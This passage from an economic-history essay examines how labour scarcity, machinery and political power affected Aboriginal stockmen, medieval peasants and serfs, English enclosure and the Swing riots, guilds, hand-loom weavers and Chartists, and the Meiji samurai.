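In the last case, it makes little sense to ask which change was the real cause. Timing alone can't show how many stockmen were in that position, because the new machines and the new wage rules came in the same years. A good test would compare stations that had access to the same machines but faced different wage rules.

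The workers could also strike, a form of leverage the bison nations had mostly lacked. In August 1966 about 200 Gurindji stockmen, domestic workers and relatives walked off Wave Hill, a station belonging to the British company Vestey. They objected to their pay and conditions and to the delay in equal wages, but they soon asked for their land back too. The protest continued for nine years, long after the company could have replaced them, and won support from unions and city voters. In 1975 the federal government gave them a lease over part of the station.

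The Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act followed in 1976. It turned reserves into Aboriginal property, let traditional owners claim other government land, and in most cases let them refuse new mineral exploration. Aboriginal people now own about half of the Northern Territory, and mining companies have to negotiate with them. The station jobs did not come back, but Aboriginal people gained political influence in the same years that their labor lost value. The act mostly covered land that no one else owned or leased, which made it easier for other Australians to accept.

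## European peasants: plague, serfdom and enclosure

The bison nations and the Aboriginal stockmen faced outsiders who did not need their work, or who soon needed less of it. European peasants experienced the opposite in the fourteenth century, when plague killed so many people that landowners had to compete for the survivors' labour. The survivors in England gained higher pay and, in time, legal freedom, while peasants in much of eastern Europe lost the freedom they had. Centuries later, many English villagers lost land and then winter work, and their riots helped win the vote for other people.

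### The Black Death in England

The plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and England in June 1348. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed about 40% of Europe's population and about 55% of England's. Fields, animals and buildings survived, so each remaining worker had more of them to work with. Later outbreaks kept the population down, and in 1400 England's labor force was still less than half its pre-plague size.

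At the time, perhaps half of English villagers were serfs, peasants who could not legally leave their lord's estate and who owed him labor or other dues. Lords wanted to keep their serfs, and employers wanted to stop wages from rising. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at roughly pre-plague levels and ordered people without enough land of their own to accept work at that pay. Local justices fined thousands of workers. Wages rose anyway, because an employer who obeyed the law could lose his workers to a neighbor who secretly paid more, leaving his crops to rot.

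Historians disagree about how much wages rose after the plague. Some series of day wages suggest that a laborer's pay bought about twice as much in the mid-fifteenth century as before the plague. *Plagued by dear labour* (2014), which draws on data from the economic historian Gregory Clark, describes the increase as smaller than many people assume, but persistent. The rise is hard to measure because farm workers received most of their pay in kind, for example as grain or meals, until the late fourteenth century, and employers increasingly paid cash from the 1370s. If a worker went from a penny a day plus a penny's worth of food to three pence and no food, his cash wage would triple, but his total pay would rise by only half. Day wages also don't show how many days people worked, and workers on yearly contracts seem to have gained less.

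In 1381 the third poll tax in four years set off a revolt in Essex and Kent that spread across much of England. Rebels entered London, killed the chancellor and the treasurer, and demanded an end to serfdom. King Richard II, who was 14, agreed and had clerks write out charters of freedom. In a clear example of the commitment problem, he revoked the charters less than three weeks later, after the rebels had gone home, and his judges had many of their leaders hanged.

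Over the next century, tenants gained much of what the rebels had failed to win by force, by moving or threatening to move. According to *Plagued by dear labour*, some lords abandoned their holdings and others had to accept almost any terms their tenants offered. Money rents replaced labor dues. By 1600 serfdom had almost disappeared from England, though no law had abolished it.

### Why eastern peasants lost their freedom

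Between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries, peasants in Poland, Bohemia, the Baltic lands, eastern Germany and Russia lost the right to move. The economist Domar (1969) explained in *The Causes of Slavery* why a shortage of workers might lead to this. If anyone can have good farmland for free, a hired worker will stay only if he earns as much as he would on his own farm, which leaves no profit for the employer. Landowners who do no farm work can then live off their estates only if the law stops peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and idle landowners, but not all three.

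Russia and the northern American colonies both had free land, but the colonies had free farmers, while Russia ended up with landowners who lived off the work of serfs. From the late fifteenth century, the Russian government needed a large army and could not pay for it from taxes, so it gave soldiers estates to live on. An estate was worth little without peasants, and after Russia began conquering the Volga region in 1552, many peasants left for the better soil there. Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. Even in the early nineteenth century, Russian writers described a landowner's standing by the number of male serfs he owned and seldom mentioned the size of his land.

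Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain England, where land also became plentiful but serfdom faded. He suggested that English landowners could not unite behind serfdom. The plague had emptied some estates more than others, and owners who had lost the most peasants wanted other lords' peasants to be free to move. More generally, his model takes the government's decisions as given, so it can't predict whether a shortage of workers will make them more or less free.

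In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, the historian Robert Brenner rejected this kind of explanation because similar changes in population had very different results in different places. He argued that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome, and that earlier conflicts had largely settled that balance. In western Germany, villages had long managed their common fields and chosen their own officials, so peasants were used to acting together. Many villages east of the Elbe were newer, and the lords' agents had founded and led them. Trade did not free eastern peasants either. The encyclopedia article *Brenner debate* summarizes his view that eastern lords tightened serfdom to grow grain for western buyers.

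*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) shows how a shortage of workers can either increase or decrease coercion. In its model, an employer spends money on coercion, such as guards or a friendly court, to make it more painful for a worker to refuse the job. Coercion is more profitable the more the value of what the worker can produce for the employer exceeds what the worker could get elsewhere. When workers become scarce, the value of their output rises because less is produced and prices go up, but what they could get elsewhere also rises because other employers want workers. Coercion increases if the value of their output rises by more than what they could get elsewhere, and decreases if it rises by less.

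Suppose, using made-up numbers, that V is 10 and U is 6 before a plague. If V rises to 12 and U to 10, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 and lords have less reason to use force. If V rises to 14 and U only to 7, the gap grows to 7. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe was more like the first case and eastern Europe more like the second. Demand from western cities raised the price of eastern grain, while the east had few towns where a runaway serf could make a living. In their model, a coerced worker is worse off under a more productive employer, because that employer has more to gain from coercion.

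Records from eastern estates fit this account. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2018) studied more than 11,000 serf villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia and found that lords demanded more forced labor where there was more land per household. In most villages, 10% more land per household was associated with 2 to 3.4% more forced labor by people working alone and 5 to 10% more by people working with draft animals. The link was weaker where workers were scarcest, because serfs there needed most of their time to feed themselves. Living near a town did not reduce forced labor. Townspeople restricted the rural crafts and trades that competed with their own, which took away one of the few other ways serfs could earn money.

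The Bohemian figures cover a single period, so they can't show what happened after a sudden loss of people. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, followed Estonian estates through three plagues. The last, in 1710–12, killed an estimated 57% of the population but hit neighboring estates very unevenly, and Raster found nothing in their soil, roads or farming to explain the differences. Afterwards, the estates that had lost more of their people demanded more days of forced labor for the same amount of land. The landowners, mostly ethnic Germans, controlled access to the towns and returned each other's runaways. Serfdom ended there in 1816–19, and former serfs could then move if they registered with the police. Those who moved went, on average, to estates that demanded 2.3 fewer days of work a week for about six hectares of land.

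This evidence counts against Brenner's claim that population mattered little, but political power could still have mattered a lot. A serf's chance of earning a living elsewhere depended on whether towns would admit him and whether lords would send him back, and both were political decisions.

### The plague's effects in Germany

The share of peasants who died may also have mattered. Neighboring lords can keep an agreement not to take each other's workers if only a few peasants die, but if half die, each lord gains so much by breaking the agreement that it collapses, and guarding every remaining worker becomes too expensive. This idea can be tested in Germany, because the plague devastated much of the west and southwest while many eastern towns escaped fairly lightly.

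German towns in areas hit harder by the plague were more likely to start electing mayors or councils between 1300 and 1500, though usually only male property owners voted. More than five centuries after the plague, land ownership was still more equal in the districts around the worst outbreaks. Voters there also gave less support to the Conservative Party, which defended the privileges of the landed nobility. In the 1871 election, the Conservative vote share was 11 to 14 percentage points lower where exposure to the plague had been one standard deviation higher. In July 1932, the Nazi vote share was 3 to 9 points lower for the same difference in exposure.

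Much of this is a contrast between east and west, which also differed in other ways. Statistical controls for factors such as rivers, ports and early towns cannot account for everything that happened over five hundred years. But the two regions do seem to have diverged soon after the plague. Dittmar and Bosshart find in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* that eastern and western German cities developed at a similar pace before it. Afterward, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west. They attribute the difference to politics, which was already more fragmented in the west before the plague.

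### When workers became plentiful again

England's population grew quickly in the sixteenth century and real wages fell. By the early seventeenth century, much of the rise in wages since the plague had been lost. Jedwab and colleagues report that the rise in incomes lasted in only some parts of Europe.

The shortage of workers that had helped end English serfdom passed, but serfdom did not return. Part of the reason may be that landowners would have gained little by restoring it. Domar observed that in a crowded country a free laborer costs little more than a serf, while the land earns a good rent.

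Freedom from serfdom did not give peasants secure possession of land. Brenner argued that many English peasants held their land on terms that let the lord charge more when it passed to a new tenant, while French peasants more often established firm rights to theirs. This made it easier for English landlords to build up large farms.

### Parliamentary enclosure

In 1750 many English villages still farmed in open fields. A typical one had three huge unfenced fields, and each farmer owned strips scattered across all of them. After the harvest, villagers with common rights could graze their animals on the stubble. They could also use meadows, woods and rough pasture to keep a cow, cut turf for fuel or dig clay for building. Enclosure abolished these rights and replaced the scattered strips with compact private fields surrounded by hedges, fences or walls.

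Enclosing a whole parish by private agreement required every landowner's consent, but an act of Parliament could override those who refused. According to *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the owners of three-quarters of the land by value could petition for an act. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) adds that this threshold was a custom rather than a fixed rule. People at the time spoke of three-quarters or four-fifths, Parliament sometimes accepted less, and no law set a figure until 1836, when it became two-thirds.

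Because consent was measured by the value of the land, a few large owners could outvote everyone else. If one family owned 80% of a parish and forty others shared the rest, all forty could object and still lose. Villagers who owned no land did not count. Petitioners still had to post their plan on the church door for three Sundays, a committee of Parliament heard objections, and about a fifth of the bills failed. Once an act passed, people could claim compensation for their rights at commissioners' meetings, but informal rights were hard to prove.

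Most historians now think the process involved little corruption, but it favored people with money. Surveys, legal fees, roads and fences cost at least £12 an acre on average, and landowners had to pay their share at once. A farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, so some small owners probably had to sell. After enclosure at Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63% of the parish.

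### Did enclosure raise output?

Heldring and colleagues compiled data on all 5,383 enclosure acts. Simply comparing parishes with and without an act could mislead, because many parishes without one had already enclosed much of their land by agreement. Those parishes had less to gain from an act and may already have had good yields. The researchers therefore needed a factor that made an act more likely but was otherwise unrelated to a parish's farming.

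Heldring and colleagues used the committees that examined the bills. Members usually came from the same part of the country as the parish and had considerable freedom in how strictly they applied the rules. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of enclosure petitions that had succeeded in the 350 nearest other parishes. This share is their *instrument*, a source of variation that should affect harvests only by making an act more or less likely.

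By this method, an act raised wheat yields by about 45%. It also raised inequality in land values by 22 points on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 for one owner holding everything. The average parish scored 74. These estimates apply to parishes where a more lenient committee could have changed whether an act passed, and those parishes mostly had a lot to gain. Across all parishes, the average effect on yields was 75 to 78% smaller, or about 10%.

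The method could still give wrong results if lenient committees happened to serve regions where farming was improving for other reasons. Heldring and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the closest parishes, which makes this less likely. The yield records also have gaps, because they come from surveys of tithes (the share of farm output owed to the church or to private owners of that right), and enclosure had already ended tithes in many parishes.

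Earlier research found smaller gains. The economic historian Robert Allen compared 231 farms that the writer Arthur Young described on a tour in 1768–70 and found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed parishes. In later work he put wheat yields just 1.9% higher in enclosed parishes. Heldring and colleagues reply that such comparisons have the problem their instrument is meant to solve. But their own rent figures also suggest a modest effect. Enclosure raised rents by about 25%, which implies a productivity gain of about 7.5% if land made up 30% of national income. The 45% figure is best read as the gain enclosure could bring in the parishes that stood to benefit most.

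Allen's findings also suggest that if rents rose while farms produced little more, landlords gained mostly by taking a larger share of what the land already yielded.

### What laborers lost

Karl Marx called the enclosure acts a form of robbery and argued that they drove country people into the factories. Heldring and colleagues' findings partly support him. More people left parishes that had an enclosure act, and those who left were more likely than other migrants to go to industrial areas. They were more likely to go there mostly because the enclosed parishes tended to be closer to those areas. They were also no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

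The historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor questioned another part of the standard story in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001). He argued that by the late eighteenth century most laborers in lowland England had no legal common rights to lose. These rights were usually attached to a particular cottage or piece of land. Many laborers rented cottages without them, and where a cottage did have grazing rights, the owner often let them to a farmer rather than to the tenant. On this view, most laborers already lived mainly on wages before enclosure, and those with the most to lose were small landowners and the minority of cottagers who kept a cow.

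Other historians answer that poor villagers also gathered fuel and grazed animals by custom, without a legal right, and that these practices left few records. Both sides could be right about different villages. A family without a cow might still have relied on the common for winter fuel. Either way, by 1830 most farm laborers in southern England had very little to live on besides wages and poor relief.

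### The Swing riots

Paid work was scarcest in winter, when the main job on grain farms was threshing, or beating the grain loose from the stalks by hand. Threshing machines, often powered by horses, could do this with far fewer workers. In August 1830 laborers in Kent destroyed one, and unrest soon spread across southern and eastern England. Crowds broke machines and demanded higher pay. Others burned haystacks or sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", the name of an invented leader. There were nearly 3,000 incidents by 1832.

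In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farms to locate threshing machines. Parishes with machines had more riots. But farmers might have bought machines because they were already on bad terms with their workers, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, and parishes with more heavy soil had both more machines and more riots. Wheat districts may have had worse winter unemployment even without the machines, so the soil comparison is not conclusive.

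The machines led to less rioting where laborers could find other work nearby, and to more where enclosure had made them poorer. Laborers who had lost the use of the common had less to fall back on when the winter work disappeared.

Many farmers gave in to the rioters and raised wages or stopped using their machines, at least for a time. But the government sent in troops and set up special courts. It hanged nineteen people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

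The riots may have done more for parliamentary reform. Most of them took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, so the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck could compare the results before and after. Their *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) found that English constituencies with more riots within 10 kilometers elected more supporters of reform in 1831. The few people who could vote seem to have decided that reform was safer than further unrest. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the 1832 Reform Act as a concession to the threat of revolt.

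A small shift in votes could have mattered, because the first reform bill survived an important House of Commons vote in March 1831 by only 302 to 301. After the election, the reformers had a large majority. But the Swing riots were only part of the pressure for reform. France had just had a revolution, reform associations were organizing in the towns, and serious riots broke out in Bristol and Nottingham after the House of Lords rejected a second bill in October 1831.

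The act gave the vote to much of the urban middle class and to better-off tenant farmers. Farm laborers almost never owned or rented enough property to qualify, and neither did most hand-loom weavers, whose trade was collapsing in the same decades. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law, which aimed to stop paying relief to able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse. Many farm laborers had depended on that relief in winter. Most male farm laborers could not vote until after 1884, by which time the landlords' own wealth and power had begun to decline.

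## Craft guilds and hand-loom weavers

For centuries, master craftsmen in most European towns had a legal right to their work, unlike the farm laborers who broke threshing machines. A baker or tailor could usually open a business only if he belonged to his trade's local guild. Hand-loom weavers in Britain's cotton industry had no such protection, so almost anyone could take up their trade. Machines eventually replaced them.

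### How a guild made money

A guild was an association of masters, who owned workshops and employed others. According to Sheilagh Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), a weavers' guild might have the sole right in its district to make and sell certain cloths, buy the yarn for them and hire the workers. Its members could therefore charge customers more, and pay suppliers and workers less, than under open competition. Courts enforced these rights. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. In Bohemia a court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

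In return for this protection, guilds gave rulers gifts, taxes, cheap loans and sometimes military service. Between 1598 and 1760, one German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings each year on lobbying and disputes with outsiders. Black's *Guild Polities* describes how craft guilds also took on an openly political role in a number of towns in the later Middle Ages. In Florence, from the late thirteenth century, only guild members could sit on the city's governing council.

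Guild entry fees give a rough idea of what the monopoly was worth. They averaged more than a year's income, according to Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, which summarizes her book *The European Guilds* and its 17,384 observations from 23 societies. In sixteenth-century Paris, the grocers' guild charged a journeyman, a trained worker who was not yet a master, about nine years' wages. Masters were a minority, making up 12 to 13% of the inhabitants of London and Augsburg and at most 5% in Paris and Florence. Nearly all guilds barred Jews, as well as women who were not masters' widows. Many also turned away migrants, religious minorities and the descendants of serfs.

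Defenders of guilds say guilds trained workers and guaranteed quality. Ogilvie replies that 60% of Italian guilds had no training requirements, and that guild inspectors were too lenient with their own members. She also links strong guilds to slow economic growth. The historian Jan de Vries (2019), reviewing *The European Guilds*, finds that link unconvincing because the countries with weak guilds differed from the rest of Europe in so many other ways. The evidence that guilds kept people out is much stronger than the evidence that they slowed growth.

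### How the masters lost their monopoly

Guilds had little control outside their towns. After about 1500, production increasingly moved to the countryside. The Flemish textile district of Hondschoote alone had tens of thousands of producers and traders who belonged to no guild. In England, the Crown confiscated the guilds' religious property during the Reformation and rarely granted new charters outside London. Only about a quarter of the English guilds of 1500 still existed in 1600. Industry later grew fastest in towns like Manchester and Birmingham, where guilds were powerless or absent. In most other countries, guilds persuaded governments to hold back their rural competitors and kept much of their power until the late eighteenth century.

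France's finance minister, Turgot, abolished the country's guilds by law in 1776, but the Crown restored them within months after unrest among journeymen. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished them for good in 1791 and let anyone who bought a license practice any trade. Tens of thousands of men and women applied to enter occupations that guilds had controlled, which suggests that the masters had been keeping many people out. Masters kept their workshops, tools and customers, so they lost a privilege but could still earn a living. Some officials blamed abolition for shoddy goods and unruly workers, and over the next thirty years the government several times considered bringing guilds back.

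Journeymen gained less than they had hoped. In the spring of 1791 many in Paris were striking for higher pay, and in June the Assembly responded with a law against trade associations. It forbade people in the same trade to elect officers, agree on wages or petition officials as a group (*Le Chapelier Law*, Center for History and New Media). Organizers faced a fine of 500 livres and lost their rights as active citizens for a year. The law covered employers as well as workers and kept trade unions illegal until 1884.

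By then English craftsmen relied less on guilds than on a statute of 1563, which let magistrates set wages and required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades. Parliament repealed the wage rules in 1813 and the apprenticeship rule in 1814. The economic history *The Industrial Revolution* reports 300,000 signatures against repealing the apprenticeship rule and 2,000 in favor. Parliament had already dropped the rule for wool weaving, where fully trained weavers had tried to use it against employers who hired untrained men.

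Hansard records the parliamentary debate over the repeal. Serjeant Onslow, who proposed it, said that most manufacturing workers had never served a legal apprenticeship, so the rule threatened them rather than protecting them. He argued that when the buckle trade failed, strict enforcement would have stopped thousands from changing trades and left them to starve or live on poor relief. Opponents pointed out that in many towns a man earned the vote by serving a seven-year apprenticeship, so fewer apprentices would mean fewer voters.

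### The rise and fall of hand-loom weaving

Cotton is spun into yarn, which is then woven into cloth on a loom. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By 1795, machines had cut this to about 300 hours (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). The machines replaced hand spinners but increased demand for weavers by making yarn cheap and plentiful. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home, so many former spinners took it up. Between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

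The power loom, used in factories, did the same work as a hand-loom weaver. In the first decade of the nineteenth century it was hardly faster than a hand loom. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833.

| Year | Hand-loom cotton weavers | Cotton factory workers, including spinners |
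|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Earnings collapsed long before the number of weavers fell. The average hand-loom weaver earned 20 shillings a week in 1806, about twice a factory worker's pay. By 1820 it was just over 8 shillings, and by 1830 about 6. A family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. Rent, loom repairs and similar costs took more than 4 of those 12 shillings, leaving less than 8 for food and clothing. Some of these figures come from inquiries the weavers had asked for, so witnesses may have exaggerated, but people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

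Acemoglu and Johnson attribute most of this fall in pay to the power loom, but their figures suggest another cause as well. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were falling soon after 1800, when almost nobody used power looms. Even in 1820, factories employed only about 11,000 weavers. The number of hand-loom weavers had more than doubled since 1788, and no guild limited entry, so overcrowding probably pushed pay down first. The power loom then kept pay from recovering.

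Many hand-loom weavers stayed in the trade despite its low pay. The historian David Landes thought they were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. At home they had chosen their own hours and worked alongside their children, and many saw factory work as a fall in status. They also had few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, and they often preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The historian Duncan Bythell found that weavers left the trade slowly until factory work in the cotton districts expanded in the 1820s.

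### Petitions, machine breaking and Chartism

The weavers first asked Parliament for a minimum wage. Petitions in 1807 carried some 130,000 signatures, but the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage bill in 1808. Thousands of weavers then gathered in Manchester, where soldiers broke up the crowd and killed one man. In 1812 weavers around Glasgow went to court, and magistrates approved a scale of wages, but employers refused to pay it. When tens of thousands of weavers stopped work, the authorities jailed the strike's leaders, and in 1813 Parliament took away the magistrates' power to set wages.

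Other textile workers, the Luddites, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. They took their name from a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. Many of them were knitters who made stockings on hand-powered frames, a technology more than two centuries old. They mainly targeted employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers or sold shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled workers who trimmed woolen cloth attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. In April 1812 a crowd attacked a power-loom mill at Middleton in Lancashire, and its defenders shot several people dead.

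Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act in March 1812, which made destroying a stocking or lace frame punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts. Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under the new act, because they could already do so under older laws. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Some knitters won temporary pay increases, but the attacks did not stop the spread of machinery.

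Many weavers concluded that they needed the vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people met at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. Cavalry rode into the crowd and killed at least 15 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. In 1826, when a quarter of Bolton's hand-loom weavers had no work and another quarter had half their usual amount, crowds in Lancashire spent three days destroying power looms. Afterward some local manufacturers tried to introduce a minimum wage, but the government would not enforce it. Without one, a firm that paid decently could lose business to one that paid less.

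The weavers had more success getting politicians to listen. A parliamentary committee heard evidence from them in 1834 and 1835, including calculations of how much food their wages would buy. A week's earnings had bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. The committee supported a bill to regulate their pay, but the Commons rejected it. A royal commission then studied the trade for several years and concluded in 1841 that the government could do little to raise weavers' pay and that the weavers should find other work.

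By then many weavers had joined the Chartists, a mass movement named after the People's Charter of 1838. The charter demanded the vote for all adult men, a secret ballot, equal electoral districts, annual elections, pay for members of Parliament and an end to the property requirement for members. The Chartists' 1839 petition had almost 1.3 million signatures and their 1842 petition had more than 3 million, but the Commons refused by large majorities to consider either. Soldiers killed more than 20 people during an armed rising at Newport in Wales in November 1839, and the government arrested hundreds of strikers and Chartists in 1842. A third petition failed in 1848, and the movement faded.

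The weavers were numerous and could cause disorder, but soldiers obeyed orders to fire on them. Strikes cost employers less once power looms could replace the strikers. The concessions in the 1832 Reform Act went mostly to middle-class people, who then had less reason to join the weavers in demanding more.

### Why wages lagged

The economist David Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, since he sat on a committee on poor relief at the time, but they have no direct evidence. Some economists read the chapter as saying that higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for workers, so he may have remained optimistic about the long run.

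Part of the explanation is that wages depend on marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add, rather than on average output per worker. Suppose ten weavers with hand looms make 10 pieces of cloth a week, and a factory then makes 40 pieces with four workers. Average output per worker has risen from 1 piece to 10. But if four people can already watch every loom, a fifth adds almost nothing, so an employer has no reason to pay much for one, and wages can fall even as average output rises.

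Automation can raise wages if it creates enough work elsewhere, as spinning machines did for weavers. The power loom had no similar effect, because machines already did most of the spinning and clothing was too small a part of family budgets for cheaper cloth to free up much money for other things.

Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers had little power to claim a share of the gains, an argument they take from the historian E. P. Thompson. Until 1824 the Combination Acts made it a crime for workers to bargain together over pay. Employers often agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a nearby factory, and the authorities did not intervene. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832. The factory also weakened workers directly, because the owner controlled the machines, the hours and the pace of work.

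### How long did wages stagnate?

Economists agree that hand-loom weavers' real wages, meaning what their pay could buy, collapsed, but they disagree about how much real wages rose for British workers in general. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that they nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein later found a rise of only 12% between 1780 and 1840. For 1815 to 1851, Gregory Clark estimated a rise of 51%, Robert Allen 25%, and Feinstein 21%.

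Clark and Feinstein have very similar figures for money wages, so they disagree mainly about prices, especially the price of bread. In his first index, Clark also assumed that workers spent only 18.5% of their budget on bread and flour, partly because he used figures from a political pamphlet of 1734. Feinstein put the share at about 30%. Clark later raised his figure but kept his bread prices. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, which combines parts of both. On Allen's or Feinstein's figures, real wages hardly grew before the mid-to-late 1820s, while on Clark's they began to rise in the 1810s. Every series shows steady growth by the late 1830s, when a weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been nearly 60.

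Wages also don't measure living conditions in the new industrial towns. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 toilets, and disease was common until at least the 1850s.

Cotton factory workers' real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later improvement to railways and heavy industry, which raised the demand for labor by creating new repair, design and office work, and to unions and a wider electorate, which helped workers claim more of the gains. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. But the vote can't have started the improvement, because wages began to rise well before most male factory workers could vote.

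Textile workers as a class gained influence gradually. An act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, which in practice shortened many men's hours too. From the 1850s, cotton unions and employers in some towns agreed on standard lists of piece rates. The 1867 Reform Act gave the vote to many male factory workers in towns, and laws of 1871 and 1875 gave unions firmer legal protection. These gains went to the people who worked the new machines and could stop them by striking. Some were the children of hand-loom weavers, but by 1862 only about 3,000 people still wove cotton by hand.

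## The Meiji samurai and the British landed aristocracy

Unlike the hand-loom weavers, the samurai of Japan and the landed aristocrats of Britain began as ruling classes. Both held public office largely by birth and lost that position as their countries industrialized. The Meiji government bought out the samurai within ten years of taking power. Britain's aristocrats lost their political power over more than a century, and many of their families are still rich.

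### A warrior class without wars

From 1603 to 1868 the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, kept the country at peace, while some 250 to 300 lords governed their own domains. Samurai had once been warriors who lived off their own land, but by the early seventeenth century the lords had moved most of them into towns. In peacetime they worked mainly as civil servants and lived on hereditary stipends measured in koku of rice (about 150 kilograms each).

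In 1868 lower-ranking samurai from a few domains, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogunate and set up a central government under the Emperor Meiji. Three years later the new government abolished the domains, and the lords gave them up peacefully. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and many lords were relieved to escape the debts, according to *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021). The lords received pensions and noble titles, and the government took over the samurai's stipends. The roughly 400,000 samurai households made up nearly 5% of the population, but their stipends accounted for more than 30% of state spending.

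Yamada (2023) points out in *Reverse Modernization Analysis* that the old elite in most countries lived off land, but the samurai had none. A treasury paid their income, so whoever controlled it could end the payments by decree.

### From stipends to bonds

The government began by cutting samurai stipends. *The Samurai Disestablished*, by Sakeda and Akita, describes Abei Iwane, a samurai from a domain that had fought on the losing side in 1868. His father had a hereditary stipend of 65 koku a year, but by 1873 Abei's was 16.

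A conscription law of January 1873 made men of every class liable for military service, which ended the samurai's monopoly on fighting. From that December, samurai with stipends below 100 koku could choose to give them up for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8% interest. The government also offered to sell them land cheaply. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874. In the three years after the first offer, 94,656 samurai accepted.

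Abei wanted to accept but could not, because officials in his prefecture, probably worried about how the samurai would live, were refusing to let them give up their stipends. In 1874 he wrote the governor a furious letter, arguing that a person who takes unearned income for a day deprives someone else of a day's labor. Few samurai felt that way, and in his area no more than a fifth were willing to give up theirs.

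In 1876 the government banned most samurai from carrying swords in public and made the exchange compulsory, this time entirely in bonds. Basco and Tang, in *The Samurai Bond*, reproduce the official scale. The smallest stipends brought bonds worth 14 years' income at 7% interest, and the largest brought 5 years' income at 5%. The table applies it to three people:

| | Low-ranking samurai | High-ranking samurai | Former lord |
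|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly stipend | 20 yen | 1,200 yen | 80,000 yen |
| Value of bonds | 280 yen | 9,000 yen | 400,000 yen |
| Yearly interest | 19.60 yen | 450 yen | 20,000 yen |
| Interest as share of old stipend | 98% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Share after prices doubled | 49% | 19% | 12.5% |

The scale favored people with small stipends and those who had waited, but most households could not live on the interest. A samurai with a small stipend who volunteered in 1873 got six years' income, while one who held out until 1876 could get up to fourteen, though none of it in cash.

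Inflation then cut the value of the interest, which was a fixed sum in yen. The government printed money to pay for a war against rebel samurai in 1877, and new banks issued notes backed by the samurai's own bonds. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the low-ranking samurai's interest bought about half as much rice. Prices fell in the early 1880s, which restored much of the interest's value for samurai who still had their bonds, but many had lost theirs in bad investments.

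The government kept its promise to repay the bonds, finishing in 1906. By then the samurai could no longer threaten it, but default would have hurt others too. Investors had put more than a quarter of the bonds into national banks, whose number grew from 6 in 1876 to 153 in 1879. Samurai and nobles together supplied 76% of these banks' capital in 1879, although much of that money came from a few former lords.

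### Revolt and new jobs

Four major revolts broke out within about a year after the sword ban and the compulsory exchange. In the last and largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution who had left the government in 1873. The government defeated them with an army made up largely of conscripts, many of them farmers' sons, which showed that the state could fight without a warrior class.

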